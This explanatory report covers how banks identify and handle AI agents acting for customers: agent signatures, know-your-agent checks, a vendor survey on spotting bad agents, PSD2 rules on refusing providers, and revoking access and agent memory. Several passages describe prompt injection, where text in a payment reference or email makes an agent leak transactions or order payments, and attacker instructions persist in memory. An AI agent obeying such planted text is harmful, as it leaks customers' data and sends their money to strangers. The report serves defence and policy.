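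A bank could use these signatures to treat known agents differently, for example by letting them view balances but not make payments. A malicious bot can leave out the signature and pretend to be a human customer. An agent running on a customer's own computer may also have no company to publish a key for it. The bank therefore can't infer much from a missing signature until most legitimate agents use one.

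"Know your agent" schemes verify the identity of AI agents, much as banks' "know your customer" checks verify the identity of new clients. A growing number of companies sell these agent checks, and Skyfire's KYAPay builds them into a payment system for autonomous agents. Visa and Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies shopping agents. FDX observes that the market focuses more on verifying the agent than on linking it to the customer who authorised it. A bank needs to do both, because a well-known assistant may be acting for someone who has no right to the account.

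None of these methods reveals a hijacked agent. The signature shows which software sent a request, but the software signs whatever request the model produces. If text in a payment reference causes the model to request three months of transactions, the agent will sign that request with its usual key. Verifying the customer's identity does not help either, because the customer did authorise the agent and may still be using it.

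Identifying agents is more useful once a bank suspects an attack. If 100 customers report false payments, a bank that has recorded each agent's identity can check whether they all used the same agent. If they did, the bank can warn the agent's operator and look for other customers at risk. Without that record, the cases may look like 100 unrelated invoice frauds.

### How well banks tell agents apart

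Public evidence on detecting misuse is limited, and some of it comes from companies that sell solutions. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain by Darwinium, which sells AI fraud prevention. Among banks, 52 per cent could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40 per cent.

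The survey asked managers what they believe about their systems and did not test the systems themselves. About 200 respondents worked for banks and fintech firms combined, so the 52 per cent comes from a smaller group than the headline sample. If 100 of them worked for banks, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

Respondents also disagreed about what to do with legitimate agents. By default, 48 per cent allow them and monitor them afterwards, while 31 per cent block any they haven't explicitly permitted. Many organisations block legitimate bots, and respondents estimated the lost revenue at an average of 3 million dollars a year per organisation. Darwinium has an interest in this number too, because it sells help in telling bots apart.

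The main finding is still plausible, and it fits what unnamed sources said when large American banks began blocking outside agents in October 2026. But the survey covers the easier problem of telling good agents from bad ones. A bank that can do this could still fail to notice when a good agent is following a stranger's instructions.

### When a bank may refuse a provider

A European bank cannot disconnect a licensed provider merely because it suspects an attack through that provider. Article 68 of PSD2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), lets a bank deny a provider access to an account only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons". The reasons must relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that provider, which includes starting an unauthorised or fraudulent payment.

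The bank must tell the customer that it is denying access and why. It should do so beforehand if possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break the law. It must also report the incident immediately to the supervisory authority, which assesses the case and can take its own measures. The bank has to restore access once the reasons for denying it no longer exist.

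This rule is hard to apply to deceived agents. If an agent orders a payment to Novak that the customer never requested, the bank can argue that the provider started an unauthorised payment. If the agent emails transactions to a stranger, the bank sees only a permitted request, and the evidence of a leak is in the operator's log. The provider may also respond that it had the customer's consent and that someone else committed the fraud.

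Article 68 also refers to access to "a payment account", which suggests that the bank needs grounds for each account it blocks a provider from accessing. Those grounds are easy to show for one victim, but harder to show for 10,000 customers who use the same vulnerable agent when only a few have lost money. Finding the same malicious payment reference in all 10,000 transaction histories would strengthen the bank's case, even if none of those customers had been harmed yet.

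The bank has more freedom when an agent uses the customer's own login. If the contract allows it, the bank may block a payment instrument, such as a card or the agreed procedure for ordering payments online, when it suspects unauthorised or fraudulent use. EU law does not require the same level of evidence for this step. Blocking the login also locks out the customer, so the bank must unblock or replace it once the reason for blocking it no longer applies.

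If a single payment looks suspicious, the bank can require strong customer authentication. The customer can then stop that payment without losing the agent's other services.

### How a customer withdraws consent

A customer can usually disconnect an account in the provider's app, and the provider should then stop using its token. Many banks also show a list of connected providers, and the PSR will require a permission dashboard. In an emergency, cancelling the token at the bank is safest, because no firm further along the chain can then use it to fetch new data or submit orders.

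Disconnecting the account only in the AI assistant may leave other connections open. If the assistant reaches the bank through an MCP server and an aggregator, removing the MCP connector stops the assistant from calling the server, but the aggregator may still hold a valid token and continue to collect transactions. The customer should therefore check each service in the chain. If the agent has the online-banking password, the customer must also change it.

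Cancelling a token does not reverse what the agent has already done. Any standing order the agent set up continues, and any payee it added stays on the trusted list. After an attack, the customer should check both, along with spending limits, contact details and any other permissions the agent might have granted.

### Data that remains in the agent's memory

Revoking a token stops the agent from receiving new data but does not delete the data it already has. FDX points out that this was true before agents. A customer who disconnects a bank from a payment app would probably expect the app to remember the account number. In an ordinary database, though, a developer can find and delete all the records linked to one customer's bank connection.

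An agent may keep the same information in less obvious places. In an example from FDX, an agent has added six months of transactions to a vector store before the customer revokes access. A vector store saves pieces of text with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so the agent can find related pieces later. The agent may also have written summaries of the customer's spending or used the data in past conversations.

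These summaries are difficult to delete selectively. A note that a customer "can save about 300 euros a month" may combine transactions from two banks with something the customer said in a chat. If the customer disconnects one bank, the developer has to decide whether to delete the note, recalculate it or keep it. That decision is much easier if the software records the sources of every note when the agent writes it.

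FDX leaves open whether the industry needs a new standard for this or whether contracts and regulation should deal with it. EU data-protection law already gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many cases, including when they withdraw the consent a firm relied on. But a firm can fully honour that right only if it can find every copy of the data.

Data left in an agent's memory can cause further harm after an attack. Another injected instruction, perhaps in an email, could make the agent reveal old transactions even after it loses access to the bank. The memory may also contain the attacker's instructions, and if the customer reconnects the bank without clearing the memory, the agent may use its restored access to follow them.
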